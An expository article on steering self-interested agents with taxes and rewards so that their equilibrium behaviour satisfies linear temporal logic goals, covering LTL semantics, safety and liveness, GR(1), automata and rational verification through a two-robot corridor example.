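# Temporal logic goals for multi-agent systems and the synthesis of incentives

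## What is the problem of steering self-interested agents towards a stated goal?

A multi-agent system is a collection of decision-makers, such as delivery robots, trading programs or electricity producers, that act in a shared environment and affect one another's results. Each agent pursues its own goal, but often someone outside the system has a goal for the whole. For example, a warehouse owner wants no collisions, and a grid operator wants supply to match demand. Incentive design is the study of how that outside party can change what the agents pay or earn so that self-interested agents produce the behaviour the party wants. In one branch of the field, which grew out of program verification, researchers write the wanted behaviour as a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for describing how events follow one another in time, and then look for taxes or rewards that lead the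 agents to satisfy it.

Economists call the outside party the principal. It can influence the agents only by changing their costs or rewards. It makes no moves in the game and cannot give the agents orders or rewrite their goals. These terms are now also used for AI systems. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) calls for research on mechanisms that induce AI agents to act on a principal's behalf. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies one leader and many followers, where the leader anticipates how each follower will respond and picks incentives that serve the leader's objective cost-effectively. A goal written as a formula is coarser than an objective to optimise, because any course of events either satisfies it or does not.

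### Private gain and common loss

Agents that each choose well for themselves can still produce a bad result together. The textbook case is the prisoner's dilemma, which *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2026) presents as follows. Two prisoners simultaneously choose whether to confess or deny. If both deny, each serves one year; if both confess, each serves five; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. Confessing shortens a prisoner's sentence whatever the other does (from ten years to five if the other confesses, and from one to none if the other denies). Both therefore confess and serve five years, though each would have served only one if both had denied.

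In many systems, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the loss falls on somebody whom the agents have no reason to consider. *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2024) describes two robots on a grid of three squares by two. A robot loses 1 for each move and earns 3 for reaching its target. It can get there in two moves through either of two middle squares, and both routes leave it with 1. If both robots pick the same middle square, they may collide, which the designer wants to avoid. But neither robot's payoff includes the risk of collision, and neither can earn more by going another way.

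Economists worked on this kind of problem a century ago. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Pigou separates the private net product of an investment, which goes to the investor, from the social net product, which includes the effects on everyone else. Factory owners spend too little on preventing smoke because they don't pay for the damage it does to buildings and the neighbours' washing. A better contract between the owner and the customers would not help, because the neighbours are not parties to it. Pigou proposed that the state intervene with "bounties and taxes". Economists now use the term Pigouvian tax for a charge on a harmful activity, ideally equal to the harm that one more unit of it does to others. The charge makes owners take the neighbours' loss into account.

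Road congestion is the case closest to the robots. In the 1920 edition, Pigou described two roads leading to the same place. Drivers spread themselves until both roads are equally troublesome. Moving a few carts off the crowded road might greatly help the drivers left on it and barely slow the other road, so a "rightly chosen" tax on the crowded road would improve matters. *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (McDonald, 2013) shows that Pigou meant the example to illustrate industries with diminishing returns, not external harm. The economist Frank Knight replied in 1924 that a private owner of the crowded road would charge the efficient toll without any tax. Pigou dropped the example from later editions, and transport economists revived it in the 1950s as the starting point for congestion charging. Knight's reply still limits the case for a tax, which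 is weaker wherever somebody already owns the contested space and charges for it. Nobody sells passage through a warehouse corridor, so the principal has to set the price.

*Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, 2023) uses Pigouvian taxes as a model for systems of this kind. A principal taxes what the agents jointly do in a given state, adding to whatever they already pay. The 2024 paper by Gutierrez and colleagues instead uses a limited budget of rewards, much like Pigou's bounties. A Pigouvian tax puts a price on the harm and lets the polluter decide how much smoke is worth paying for. In both papers, by contrast, the right tax or reward is one under which the agents' behaviour satisfies the formula, and its size need not match any harm.

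### The game and the corridor

Researchers model the agents' situation as a concurrent game with finitely many states and infinitely many rounds. In each round, all agents choose their actions simultaneously. The current state and the joint action (the list of everyone's choices) determine the next state. States carry labels, which are simple facts such as "robot 1 has just delivered", and these labels are the basic propositions in formulas.

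In symbols, a concurrent game consists of

- a finite set S of states, with a starting state s₀;
- agents 1, …, n, each with a finite set Acᵢ of actions;
- a transition function T : S × Ac₁ × … × Acₙ → S, which gives the next state;
- a labelling function L, which gives the set of labels true in each state;
- for each agent i, a goal γᵢ or a payoff that agent i tries to make as large as possible.

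Hyland and colleagues also assign each agent a cost for every pair of state and joint action. A tax in their model is a non-negative number added to that cost.

A toy example, simpler than those in the literature, is enough to show how the pieces fit. Two robots carry parcels through a corridor with room for one. Each round, each robot chooses "go" or "wait", and every joint action is available from every state. The outcome depends only on the latest choices:

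| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Next state | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| go | wait | D₁ | d₁ (robot 1 delivers) |
| wait | go | D₂ | d₂ (robot 2 delivers) |
| go | go | J | c (the robots jam) |
| wait | wait | s₀ | none |

Robot i wants to deliver infinitely often, meaning that after every round, it will eventually make another delivery. The principal wants to prevent jams from ever occurring. There are no costs until the principal imposes a tax.

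These goals are compatible, since they are all met if the robots take turns. But the robots' own goals do not rule out jams. A robot that jams a thousand times and then keeps delivering forever still achieves its goal, even though the principal's goal failed at the first jam.

### Runs that never end

One play of the game produces a run, the infinite sequence of states and joint actions

s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …

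in which each state sₖ₊₁ is T(sₖ, aₖ). No robot works for ever, so the infinity needs a reason. Brice gives one with the example of a hydroelectric dam whose controller must meet every request for power. The dam will receive some finite number of requests in its lifetime, but it is hard to put an upper bound on that number, and a controller built to succeed for exactly ten thousand requests would be a strange piece of engineering. An infinite run stands for "as long as the system operates". It also removes the last round, in which an agent could misbehave with no future left to worry about.

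Costs summed over an infinite run may grow without limit, so Hyland and colleagues use the long-run average cost per round. An agent that incurs a cost of 1 in every second round has an average cost of ½, while one that incurs a cost of 1 in each of the first thousand rounds and nothing afterwards has an average cost of zero.

A strategy is an agent's rule for choosing actions from the history so far. Here each strategy is a finite-state machine, whose finitely many internal states serve as its memory. Each state prescribes one action, and after each round the current state and the joint action determine the next state. Formally, agent i's strategy is σᵢ = (Qᵢ, qᵢ⁰, nextᵢ, doᵢ), with a finite set Qᵢ of internal states, a starting state qᵢ⁰, an action rule doᵢ : Qᵢ → Acᵢ and an update rule nextᵢ : Qᵢ × Ac₁ × … × Acₙ → Qᵢ. The machines are deterministic, so one strategy per agent fixes exactly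 one run, written ρ(σ), where σ = (σ₁, …, σₙ).

Suppose both robots go in the first round. After that robot 1 alternates between going and waiting, and robot 2 alternates between waiting and going. Three internal states are enough for each machine, one for the opening move and two for the alternation. The game passes through the states

s₀, J, D₁, D₂, D₁, D₂, …

with an opening stretch and then a loop. Every run of finite-state strategies has this shape, because the whole future depends on two things only: the current state of the game and the current internal state of each machine. There are finitely many combinations of these, at most 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 in the example. After at most 36 rounds some combination must come up a second time, and from then on the machines repeat whatever they did after its first appearance. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium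 Analysis*, call such a run ultimately periodic.

A finite list of states therefore describes the entire infinite run, so an algorithm can handle it. The algorithm can check whether robot 1 delivers infinitely often by looking for d₁ in the loop alone. To check whether the robots ever jam, it must also look at the opening stretch, which is where they jam in the example.

Restricting agents to finite memory leaves nothing out when they care only about LTL goals because, according to Gutierrez and colleagues, whatever an agent can achieve with perfect recall of the history it can also achieve with a finite-state machine. When agents also care about average costs, some equilibria may need infinite memory, and Hyland and colleagues do not consider those.

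### Which runs to expect

The robots could produce a great many runs, most of them foolish. The usual way to single out the plausible ones is the Nash equilibrium, a choice of one strategy per agent from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, called such a combination "self-countering", in that each player's strategy is already a best reply to the others. Write uᵢ(ρ) for the value of run ρ to agent i, and (σ₋ᵢ, σᵢ′) for the combination σ with agent i's strategy replaced by σᵢ′. Then σ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative strategy σᵢ′,

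uᵢ(ρ(σ)) ≥ uᵢ(ρ(σ₋ᵢ, σᵢ′)).

An equilibrium run is a run that some Nash equilibrium produces. In the corridor, before any tax, uᵢ is 1 if robot i delivers infinitely often and 0 if it does not. A robot that already delivers infinitely often cannot gain by changing its machine, so a pair of machines is a Nash equilibrium exactly when no robot that fails could have succeeded with a different machine against the same opponent. Taking turns is therefore an equilibrium, but so is both robots going in every round, which the principal does not want.

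Nash proved that an equilibrium exists in every game where each player has finitely many strategies and may randomise among them. His theorem does not apply here, because there are infinitely many finite-state machines to choose from and the machines are deterministic. Suppose robot 1 wants only that the two robots make the same choice in the first round, and robot 2 wants only that they differ. Whichever machines they use, one robot misses its goal and could have achieved it by switching its first move, so this game has no equilibrium. A method that predicts behaviour from equilibrium runs therefore has to check first that such runs exist.

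### Three tasks and their difficulty

The principal writes the goal, checks it and, if the check fails, computes incentives. Writing the goal means turning a wish such as "no jams" into a formula, using operators for "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". The check, called rational verification, determines whether the formula holds on some equilibrium run, or on every one. Ordinary model checking, the standard technique for verifying programs, covers all possible runs. Gutierrez and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test for self-interested agents, since a violation hardly matters if it occurs only when an agent acts against its own interest. Computing incentives means finding a tax or reward scheme that makes the equilibrium runs satisfy the formula. For the corridor, an obvious candidate is a charge on the joint action (go, go), though whether any charge is enough depends on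 how the robots weigh costs against deliveries.

Complexity classes sort problems by how the time or memory a computer needs in the worst case grows with the size n of the input. A problem is in NP if an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n), even if finding the solution may take much longer. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly in exponential time. 2EXPTIME allows doubly exponential time, on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about 4 billion steps for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6. A problem is complete for a class if it is one of the hardest problems in that class, so that an efficient method for solving it would yield one for all the others. Model checking an LTL formula is in PSPACE. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez,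 Najib and colleagues, 2022) reports that deciding whether the formula holds on some equilibrium run is 2EXPTIME-complete when the agents also have LTL goals. The problem is PSPACE-complete when the agents instead maximise an average payoff, and NP-complete when, in addition, the principal's formula comes from a restricted fragment of the logic. As Brice cautions, a class gives only a partial view of practical difficulty, and people routinely run exponential-time algorithms on real problems.

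## How does a linear temporal logic formula express a principal's goal?

The principal must first write its goal in a form that an algorithm can check. The logic for this comes from the computer scientist Amir Pnueli, who wanted to define correctness for programs that never halt. Earlier methods compared a program's final output with its input, but an operating system has no final output and should keep answering requests for as long as it runs. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) used just two operators, F for "eventually" and G for "always". Pnueli considered letting formulas mention clock times but rejected the idea as too powerful for the purpose. He also left aside some fairness requirements, such as that the first user to ask for a resource should get it first. *On the Temporal Analysis of Fairness* (Gabbay, Pnueli and colleagues, 1980) added an "until" operator to deal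 with fairness. With it, the logic can express everything that first-order logic can express about a run using only the labels and the order of the rounds, but it still can't express some goals that a principal might have.

### Grammar and truth conditions

The modern version takes "next" (X) and "until" (U) as basic and defines F and G from them. Its formulas follow the grammar

φ ::= ⊤ | p | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ U φ

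where ⊤ is the formula that is always true and p is any label, so d₁, d₂ or c in the corridor. A formula is true or false at a given time on a given run. Write (ρ, t) ⊨ φ for "φ is true on run ρ at time t", and sₜ for the state at time t. Hyland and colleagues give these conditions:

- (ρ, t) ⊨ ⊤ at every time;
- (ρ, t) ⊨ p if state sₜ carries the label p;
- (ρ, t) ⊨ ¬φ if φ is not true at t;
- (ρ, t) ⊨ φ ∨ ψ if φ or ψ (or both) is true at t;
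- (ρ, t) ⊨ X φ if (ρ, t + 1) ⊨ φ;
- (ρ, t) ⊨ φ U ψ if there is some t′ ≥ t with (ρ, t′) ⊨ ψ, and (ρ, t″) ⊨ φ for every t″ with t ≤ t″ < t′.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at time 0. "And" (∧) and "if … then" (→) come from ¬ and ∨ in the usual way. The two remaining temporal operators are

F φ = ⊤ U φ and G φ = ¬F¬φ.

F φ is true if φ is true now or at some later time. G φ is true if φ is true now and at every later time. φ U ψ is false if ψ never becomes true, even if φ is always true. The weaker formula φ W ψ, defined as (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ, is true in that case.

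### Five goals for the corridor

Here are five goals that the owner of the corridor might have, each with its reading in English:

- G ¬c: the robots never jam.
- F G ¬c: the robots eventually stop jamming for good.
- G F d₁ ∧ G F d₂: each robot delivers infinitely often.
- (¬d₂) U d₁: robot 1 delivers at some point, and robot 2 does not deliver before then.
- G(c → F(d₁ ∨ d₂)): after every jam, some robot eventually delivers.

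The last formula has the request-response form G(p → F q), which Pnueli used to require that an operating system eventually grant every request. Programmers call G ¬c mutual exclusion, and here the shared resource is the corridor instead of a printer or block of memory.

Three runs bring out the differences. Every run starts in s₀, which has no label.

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
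| Turn-taking run | – | d₁ | d₂ | d₁ | d₂ | d₁, d₂ for ever |
| One-jam run | – | c | d₁ | d₂ | d₁ | d₂, d₁ for ever |
| Endless-jam run | – | c | c | c | c | c for ever |

We evaluate a formula from the inside out, as with F G ¬c on the one-jam run. The label c is true only at time 1, so ¬c is true at every other time. G ¬c is false at times 0 and 1, because a jam is happening or still to come, and true from time 2 onwards. Since G ¬c is true at time 2, F G ¬c is true at time 0, and the run satisfies it. But the run violates G ¬c, which is false at time 0. On the endless-jam run, G ¬c is false at every time, so the run violates both formulas. On the turn-taking run, c is never true, so the run satisfies both.

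On the turn-taking run, robot 1 delivers at times 1, 3, 5 and so on. Another delivery always lies ahead, so F d₁ is true at every time and G F d₁ holds. The same reasoning works for robot 2. The one-jam run shifts the deliveries by one round, so G F d₁ still holds. On the endless-jam run, F d₁ is false from the start, so G F d₁ fails.

(¬d₂) U d₁ holds on the turn-taking run because d₁ is true at time 1 and robot 2 does not deliver at time 0. It holds on the one-jam run because d₁ is true at time 2 and robot 2 does not deliver at time 0 or 1. It fails on the endless-jam run because robot 1 never delivers, even though robot 2 never delivers first.

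The request-response goal holds on the turn-taking run because no jam occurs. It also holds on the one-jam run, where a delivery at time 2 follows the jam at time 1. It fails on the endless-jam run, where no delivery follows.

| Goal | Turn-taking run | One-jam run | Endless-jam run |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬c | true | false | false |
| F G ¬c | true | true | false |
| G F d₁ ∧ G F d₂ | true | true | false |
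| (¬d₂) U d₁ | true | true | false |
| G(c → F(d₁ ∨ d₂)) | true | true | false |

Only G ¬c distinguishes the turn-taking run from the one-jam run. But it also holds if both robots wait forever, so an owner who wants parcels to move must add G F d₁ ∧ G F d₂.

Swapping the operators of G F d₁ gives F G d₁, which means that from some round on robot 1 delivers in every round, shutting robot 2 out. F sets no deadline, so a delivery a million rounds after the jam still counts as a response. To require a delivery within two rounds of the jam, the owner can write G(c → (X(d₁ ∨ d₂) ∨ X X(d₁ ∨ d₂))).

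### Safety and liveness

A principal who watches the corridor sees only a finite beginning of the run. Whether that is enough to detect a failure depends on the kind of goal. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this precise with two definitions:

- A goal is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which every continuation violates it too.
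- A goal is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies it.

Informally, a safety property means that something bad never happens, and a liveness property means that something good eventually does. G ¬c is a safety property, since nothing that happens after a jam can undo the violation. F G ¬c, G F d₁ and the request-response goal are liveness properties, because however the robots start, some later sequence of states would still satisfy the goal. These definitions consider all sequences of states, including ones the game does not allow, so a liveness goal can also become impossible to achieve in a game with irreversible moves, such as a robot driving off a loading dock.

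The goal (¬d₂) U d₁ is the conjunction of a safety property, (¬d₂) W d₁, and a liveness property, F d₁, but is itself neither type of property. It is not a liveness property because if robot 2 delivers first, no continuation can satisfy the goal. It is not a safety property because the endless-jam run violates it, even though at every moment in that run robot 1 could still deliver and satisfy the goal.

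Alpern and Schneider proved that every goal splits in this way. Let P be the set of runs that satisfy the goal. Let S contain every run whose finite beginnings can all be continued to some run in P, and let L contain the runs in P together with all the runs outside S. S is a safety property because every run outside it has a finite beginning that cannot be continued to a run in P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning can be continued to a run in L. If a beginning has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L, and if it has none, all its continuations are outside S and so in L. The runs in both S and L are exactly those in P. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) gave a different proof in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* and checked it by computer.

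Amjad and colleagues start by asking what a finite observation can settle. After the jam at time 1 of the one-jam run, G ¬c is definitely false, while (¬d₂) U d₁ is still open. One round later robot 1 delivers, and (¬d₂) U d₁ is definitely true. G F d₁ stays open forever, because deliveries could still stop after any number of them. A principal who needs to catch failures as they happen should therefore prefer a safety property, and can often get one by adding a deadline. The two-round version of the request-response goal is a safety property, because a missed deadline is visible as soon as it passes. *Modelling Mutual Exclusion in a Process Algebra with Time-outs* (2021) proves that a formula is a safety property if it uses only labels, negated labels, "and", "or", "next", G and W.

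Liveness goals have a different weakness, which is that two of them can each be achievable alone but not together. After any finite number of rounds, either robot 1 or robot 2 could deliver in every later round, but no run satisfies both F G d₁ and F G d₂.

### Goals that ignore the beginning

A goal is prefix-independent if changing, adding or removing a finite beginning of a run never affects whether the run satisfies the goal. Formally, for every finite sequence u and every infinite sequence w, the sequence uw satisfies the goal exactly when w does.

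G ¬c is not prefix-independent. The turn-taking run satisfies this goal, but the one-jam run, which differs only by one jam inserted after the start, violates it.

F G ¬c is prefix-independent, meaning that adding a finite beginning u to an infinite sequence w does not change whether the formula holds. The formula is false exactly when there are infinitely many jams, and u can add only finitely many. The same argument covers G F d₁, which is true exactly when there are infinitely many deliveries.

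The request-response goal shows that a liveness property need not be prefix-independent. The goal holds if both robots wait forever, because no jam occurs, but it fails if a single jam comes before the waiting, because no delivery follows. Alpern and Schneider used the same construction for requests in general.

If one run satisfies a prefix-independent goal and another violates it, no finite observation can settle whether the goal is met. Any finite beginning followed by the first run satisfies the goal, and the same beginning followed by the second violates it. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023) extends this result to properties that take numerical values, such as average response time.

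This matters for incentives because an agent's long-run average cost is also prefix-independent. If the principal taxes each jam and the robots have no other costs, each robot's average cost is zero on both the one-jam run and the turn-taking run. The tax therefore gives the robots no reason to prefer the turn-taking run, even though only that run satisfies the owner's goal if the goal is G ¬c. If the goal is F G ¬c, this problem doesn't arise, because both runs satisfy it.

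### Goals about what recurs

Many recurring goals fit a fragment of the logic called General Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1). Gutierrez and colleagues use it in the form

(G F ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ G F ψₘ) → (G F φ₁ ∧ … ∧ G F φₙ),

where each ψᵢ and φⱼ combines labels without temporal operators. It means that if all the ψs recur, then all the φs recur as well. The "1" refers to the single implication. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) explains that the form is "generalised" because each side may list several conditions.

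G F d₁ ∧ G F d₂ is a GR(1) formula with ⊤ on the left of the implication. F G ¬c is also a GR(1) formula, because it is equivalent to G F c → G F ¬⊤. Since ¬⊤ is never true, this implication holds exactly when jams occur only finitely often.

No GR(1) formula expresses their conjunction, "jams stop and both robots keep delivering". If one did, the turn-taking run would have to satisfy it, either because all the φs recur or because some ψ does not. If all the φs recur, they still recur when the robots add a jam after every second delivery, so that run would wrongly satisfy the formula. If some ψ does not recur, it must be false in both D₁ and D₂. It then also fails to recur when robot 1 delivers for ever and robot 2 never does, so that run would wrongly satisfy the formula. In *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011) name a drawback of the fragment, that it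 cannot express several such implications at once.

Formulas of this form cannot express G ¬c either, because they are all prefix-independent. But much of the literature on GR(1) uses a fuller form. In *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026) allow each side of the implication to include a condition on the start and a condition that must always hold, which makes G ¬c easy to write.

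Narter and colleagues also describe an easy mistake with recurrence, in the specification of an automatic braking system that has to keep the car moving whenever traffic allows. An earlier version assumed that "no urgent hazard" recurs and that "no warning" recurs. Both assumptions hold if urgent hazards and warnings alternate forever, but then the car can never move. They replaced the two assumptions with one, that moments with neither an urgent hazard nor a warning recur. In general, G F(p ∧ q) is stronger than G F p ∧ G F q. In the corridor, G F d₁ ∧ G F d₂ means sharing, while G F(d₁ ∧ d₂) is impossible to satisfy.

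GR(1) goals take less computation than general LTL goals because only the states that recur matter. To check a GR(1) goal on a run, an algorithm only has to check whether each ψ and each φ is true somewhere in the run's final loop. The difference is larger in synthesis, the task of building a system that satisfies a formula whatever its environment does. Synthesis for general LTL takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Bloem and colleagues solve it for GR(1) in a number of steps proportional to m·n·N², where N is the number of states and each step computes all the states from which one move can lead into a given set. However, N may grow exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state.

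The restriction is often tolerable. Bloem and colleagues wrote GR(1) specifications for two industrial circuit designs, a buffer from IBM and a controller that decides which device may use a shared data bus. According to *Spectra* (2019), which presents a specification language based on the fuller form, GR(1) covers most of the well-known LTL patterns that engineers use.

### From formula to automaton

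Algorithms usually check formulas outside GR(1) by translating them into automata. A Büchi automaton is a finite-state machine that reads the labels of a run one state at a time. It accepts the run if it visits its own accepting states infinitely often.

The automaton for G F p has two states, "yes" and "no", with "yes" accepting. It starts in "no". From either state, it moves to "yes" if the labels it reads include p and to "no" otherwise. If p is d₁, the automaton alternates between "no" and "yes" forever on the turn-taking run, so it accepts. On the endless-jam run, it never leaves "no", so it rejects.

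An automaton with two states also suffices for the request-response goal. It starts in "clear", which is accepting, moves to "pending" when it reads a jam, and returns to "clear" when it reads a delivery. The designer can get round the limits of GR(1) by adding the automaton's state to the state of the game. The request-response goal then becomes "clear recurs", which is a GR(1) formula. Bloem and colleagues use this technique to widen the range of goals their method can handle. It makes the game larger, because each automaton multiplies the number of states.

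Both automata are deterministic, meaning that each has exactly one possible move at every step. No deterministic Büchi automaton exists for F G ¬c. If one did, it would always reach an accepting state after enough jam-free rounds. We could then add a jam each time it reached an accepting state, and continue with jam-free rounds until it reached one again. This run would contain infinitely many jams but visit accepting states infinitely often, so the automaton would accept a run that it should reject.

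A nondeterministic automaton can express F G ¬c. It may have several possible moves and accepts if some sequence of moves succeeds, so it can wait in one state for any length of time and then move to an accepting state from which it cannot continue after a jam. A deterministic automaton can also express F G ¬c if it uses a richer acceptance test, such as that of a Rabin automaton, which can also specify states that the run may visit only finitely often. The "yes"/"no" automaton, with c in place of p, then works if it accepts when visits to "yes" eventually stop.

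The deterministic automata for the examples above need only two states, but other formulas can require far more. For a formula of length n, the nondeterministic Büchi automaton may need on the order of 2ⁿ states, since its states have to record which parts of the formula still have to come true. Making it deterministic can increase the number of states exponentially again, to on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ, because the new automaton must keep track of all the states the old one might be in.

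Ordinary model checking can avoid the second exponential because it only has to find one run that violates the formula, and a nondeterministic automaton is enough for that. But in a game, an agent must act before it knows what the others will do next. The right transition in a nondeterministic automaton may depend on what happens later, so the standard method makes the automaton deterministic first.

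### Tasks that end

For tasks that finish, such as clearing the day's parcels, researchers use LTLf, which has the same operators as LTL but evaluates them on finite runs. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) uses a "next" that is false at the last step, because no next state exists. The goal G ¬c ∧ F d₁ ∧ F d₂ then means that both robots deliver before the end of the shift and never jam. However, G F d₁ no longer expresses recurrence on a finite run. It is true exactly when robot 1 delivers in the last state, and so is F G d₁. The sharing goal G F d₁ ∧ G F d₂ becomes impossible, since the last state cannot be both D₁ and D₂. For the same reason, LTLf is unsuitable for judging an endless run from what has happened so far, a confusion that Amjad and colleagues warn against. The advantage of LTLf is simpler automata, since every formula has an equivalent deterministic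 automaton that only needs to end in an accepting state. That automaton can still be doubly exponential in size, and synthesis for LTLf is 2EXPTIME-complete, as it is for LTL.

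## How is a formula checked against the runs that strategic agents choose?

Ordinary model checking, which covers all the runs, settles little in the corridor. Nothing prevents both robots from going in the same round, so some run violates G ¬c, and the check fails whatever the robots want. Rational verification considers only the equilibrium runs. Let NE be the set of Nash equilibria of the game and let ρ(σ), as before, be the run that the strategies σ produce. For a formula φ, the principal can ask two questions:

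- "Some": does ρ(σ) ⊨ φ hold for at least one σ in NE?
- "Every": does ρ(σ) ⊨ φ hold for all σ in NE?

E-Nash is the problem of deciding whether a formula φ holds on some equilibrium run, and A-Nash is the problem of deciding whether it holds on every one. One algorithm can solve both, because φ holds on every equilibrium run exactly when ¬φ holds on none. But if the game has no equilibrium, every formula passes A-Nash, even a contradiction. The principal should therefore also check that an equilibrium exists, which is E-Nash for the formula ⊤. Brice calls this problem "the temptation of chaos" and proposes a stricter test for games where agents may have no rational response, which requires the formula to hold on every response that is as rational as possible.

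If the principal can publish recommended strategies, and each agent expects the others to follow them, it is enough for the formula to hold in one equilibrium. If the agents settle on an equilibrium by themselves, the principal needs the formula to hold in every equilibrium.

### From hostile environments to rational ones

The "some" question grew out of synthesis, where researchers traditionally treat everything outside the system as an opponent that may do anything. Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig (2009), in *Rational Synthesis*, objected that other agents usually have goals other than making the system fail. In their example, two computers exchange files over a network. Each has the goal of downloading infinitely often, but a download works only in a round when the other computer uploads, and neither gains anything by uploading. Against a hostile partner, neither can guarantee its goal. Suppose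 the first computer announces that it will upload in the first round and then copy whatever the second did in the previous round. The second can now download infinitely often only by uploading infinitely often, so the first achieves its goal too.

In rational synthesis, as Fisman and colleagues defined it, the input is a formula φ₀ for the system and a formula for each agent around it. The output is a strategy for the system and one for each agent. The resulting run must satisfy φ₀, and the agents' strategies must form an equilibrium once the system's strategy is fixed. The system's strategy need not be a best reply, because the designer controls the system.

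It is a Nash equilibrium for both computers to use the copying strategy. But so is neither ever uploading, because a computer whose partner never uploads can't download no matter what it does. Rational synthesis therefore selects a good equilibrium and relies on the agents to follow it. Fisman and colleagues compare the result to a technical standard, such as one from the IEEE. A programmer who expects other programs to follow the standard has no reason to depart from it.

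A group at Oxford turned from constructing strategies to checking existing systems. *Iterated Boolean Games for Rational Verification*, by Gao, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, traces the two questions to work on iterated Boolean games, where each agent controls some true-or-false variables and chooses their values in every round. Critics found these games too unlike real concurrent programs, so researchers moved to models written in a simple programming language. Wooldridge and colleagues then coined the term "rational verification".

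### An algorithm for LTL goals

With LTL goals, only an agent whose goal is not met could gain by deviating. The other agents can prevent that gain if, wherever the deviation leads, they can jointly keep the deviator from meeting its goal. The algorithm of Gutierrez and colleagues searches for a run on which they can do this for every agent whose goal is not met.

1. **Turn the goals into automata.** For each agent's goal, the algorithm builds a deterministic parity automaton. This is a finite-state machine whose states carry numbers, and it accepts a run if the smallest number that recurs infinitely often is even. Every LTL formula has such an automaton. The algorithm runs the automata alongside the game, so that a state of the enlarged game consists of a state of the original game and a state of each automaton. The agents have the same actions as before, and the equilibria are the same.
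2. **Guess who wins.** The algorithm picks a set of agents that are to achieve their goals, the winners, and treats the rest as losers. It tries all 2ⁿ sets if necessary.
3. **Find where each loser can be punished.** The punishment region of agent j is the set of states from which the other agents, acting together, can keep j from its goal whatever j does. To compute it, the algorithm solves a game with two players, in which the coalition of the others chooses its actions first and j replies.
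4. **Delete profitable deviations.** The algorithm deletes every state outside the punishment region of some loser. It also looks at each joint choice that the other agents might make in a remaining state. If loser j has any reply that leads out of j's punishment region, the algorithm deletes that joint choice with all of j's replies to it.
5. **Search what is left.** If the remaining graph contains an infinite path on which every winner's goal holds, the game has an equilibrium. To answer the "some" question, the algorithm looks for a path that satisfies φ as well.

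The path and the punishments together define the strategies. Each agent follows its part of the path and remembers whether a loser has deviated. If loser j deviates, the others switch permanently to the punishment against j. Parity conditions are prefix-independent, so what happened before the switch does not affect whether the condition holds. A goal such as F d₁ is not prefix-independent, since one delivery achieves it permanently, but the automaton's state records whether that delivery has happened.

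### The corridor without costs

The corridor needs no extra automaton states. For robot 1, whose goal is G F d₁, we can give the state D₁ the number 0 and the other three states the number 1. The smallest recurring number is then even exactly when robot 1 delivers infinitely often. For robot 2, we can likewise give D₂ the number 0 and the other states the number 1.

Robot 2 can punish robot 1 by going in every round. If robot 1 also goes, they jam, and if robot 1 waits, robot 2 delivers. Either way, robot 1 never delivers again. This works from any state, so robot 1's punishment region contains every state in the game, and by symmetry so does robot 2's. The fourth step therefore deletes nothing, whichever robots are the losers.

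Suppose the agreed run has both robots waiting forever. If robot 1 goes instead, it delivers once, because robot 2 is waiting in that round. Robot 2 then goes in every later round, and robot 1 never delivers again. Robot 1's goal requires infinitely many deliveries, so it gains nothing. The same argument covers every other run, because a robot that departs from the agreed run delivers at most once more, in the round when it departs, and a robot that already delivers infinitely often has nothing to gain. Every run that consists of an opening stretch followed by a loop is therefore an equilibrium run, and finite-state machines produce only runs of this form.

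This makes both questions trivial. If any run of a finite game satisfies an LTL formula, so does some run that ends in a loop. The answer to the "some" question is therefore yes for every formula that the robots could satisfy. The owner's wish G ¬c ∧ G F d₁ ∧ G F d₂ passes, but so does X G c, meaning that the robots jam in every round. The answer to the "every" question is yes only for formulas that are true of all runs, such as G ¬(d₁ ∧ d₂), which just restates that the robots can't both deliver at once. Equilibrium excludes nothing here, so the owner learns no more than from ordinary model checking.

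The punishments behind this result may require robot 2 to jam forever to stop robot 1, and so fail its own goal. A Nash equilibrium allows this threat because robot 2 never has to carry it out, but some other solution concepts are stricter about such threats.

### When equilibrium does exclude runs

The deletion step has an effect in a slightly different corridor, where the first robot to deliver locks the other out and delivers in every round from then on. Robot 1's punishment region becomes every state except D₁, and robot 2's becomes every state except D₂.

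- If both robots are to lose, neither may ever wait, because the other could then go and win. The only joint action left is (go, go), so the robots jam for ever.
- If only robot 1 is to win, robot 1 may not wait before its first delivery, because robot 2 could then go and win. The robots may jam any number of times, and then robot 1 delivers for ever.
- If only robot 2 is to win, the same holds with the robots exchanged.

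No run lets both robots win, so they never both wait on an equilibrium run, although the game allows them to. The formula X G(d₁ ∨ d₂ ∨ c) therefore fails ordinary model checking but holds on every equilibrium run, including those where the robots jam for ever.

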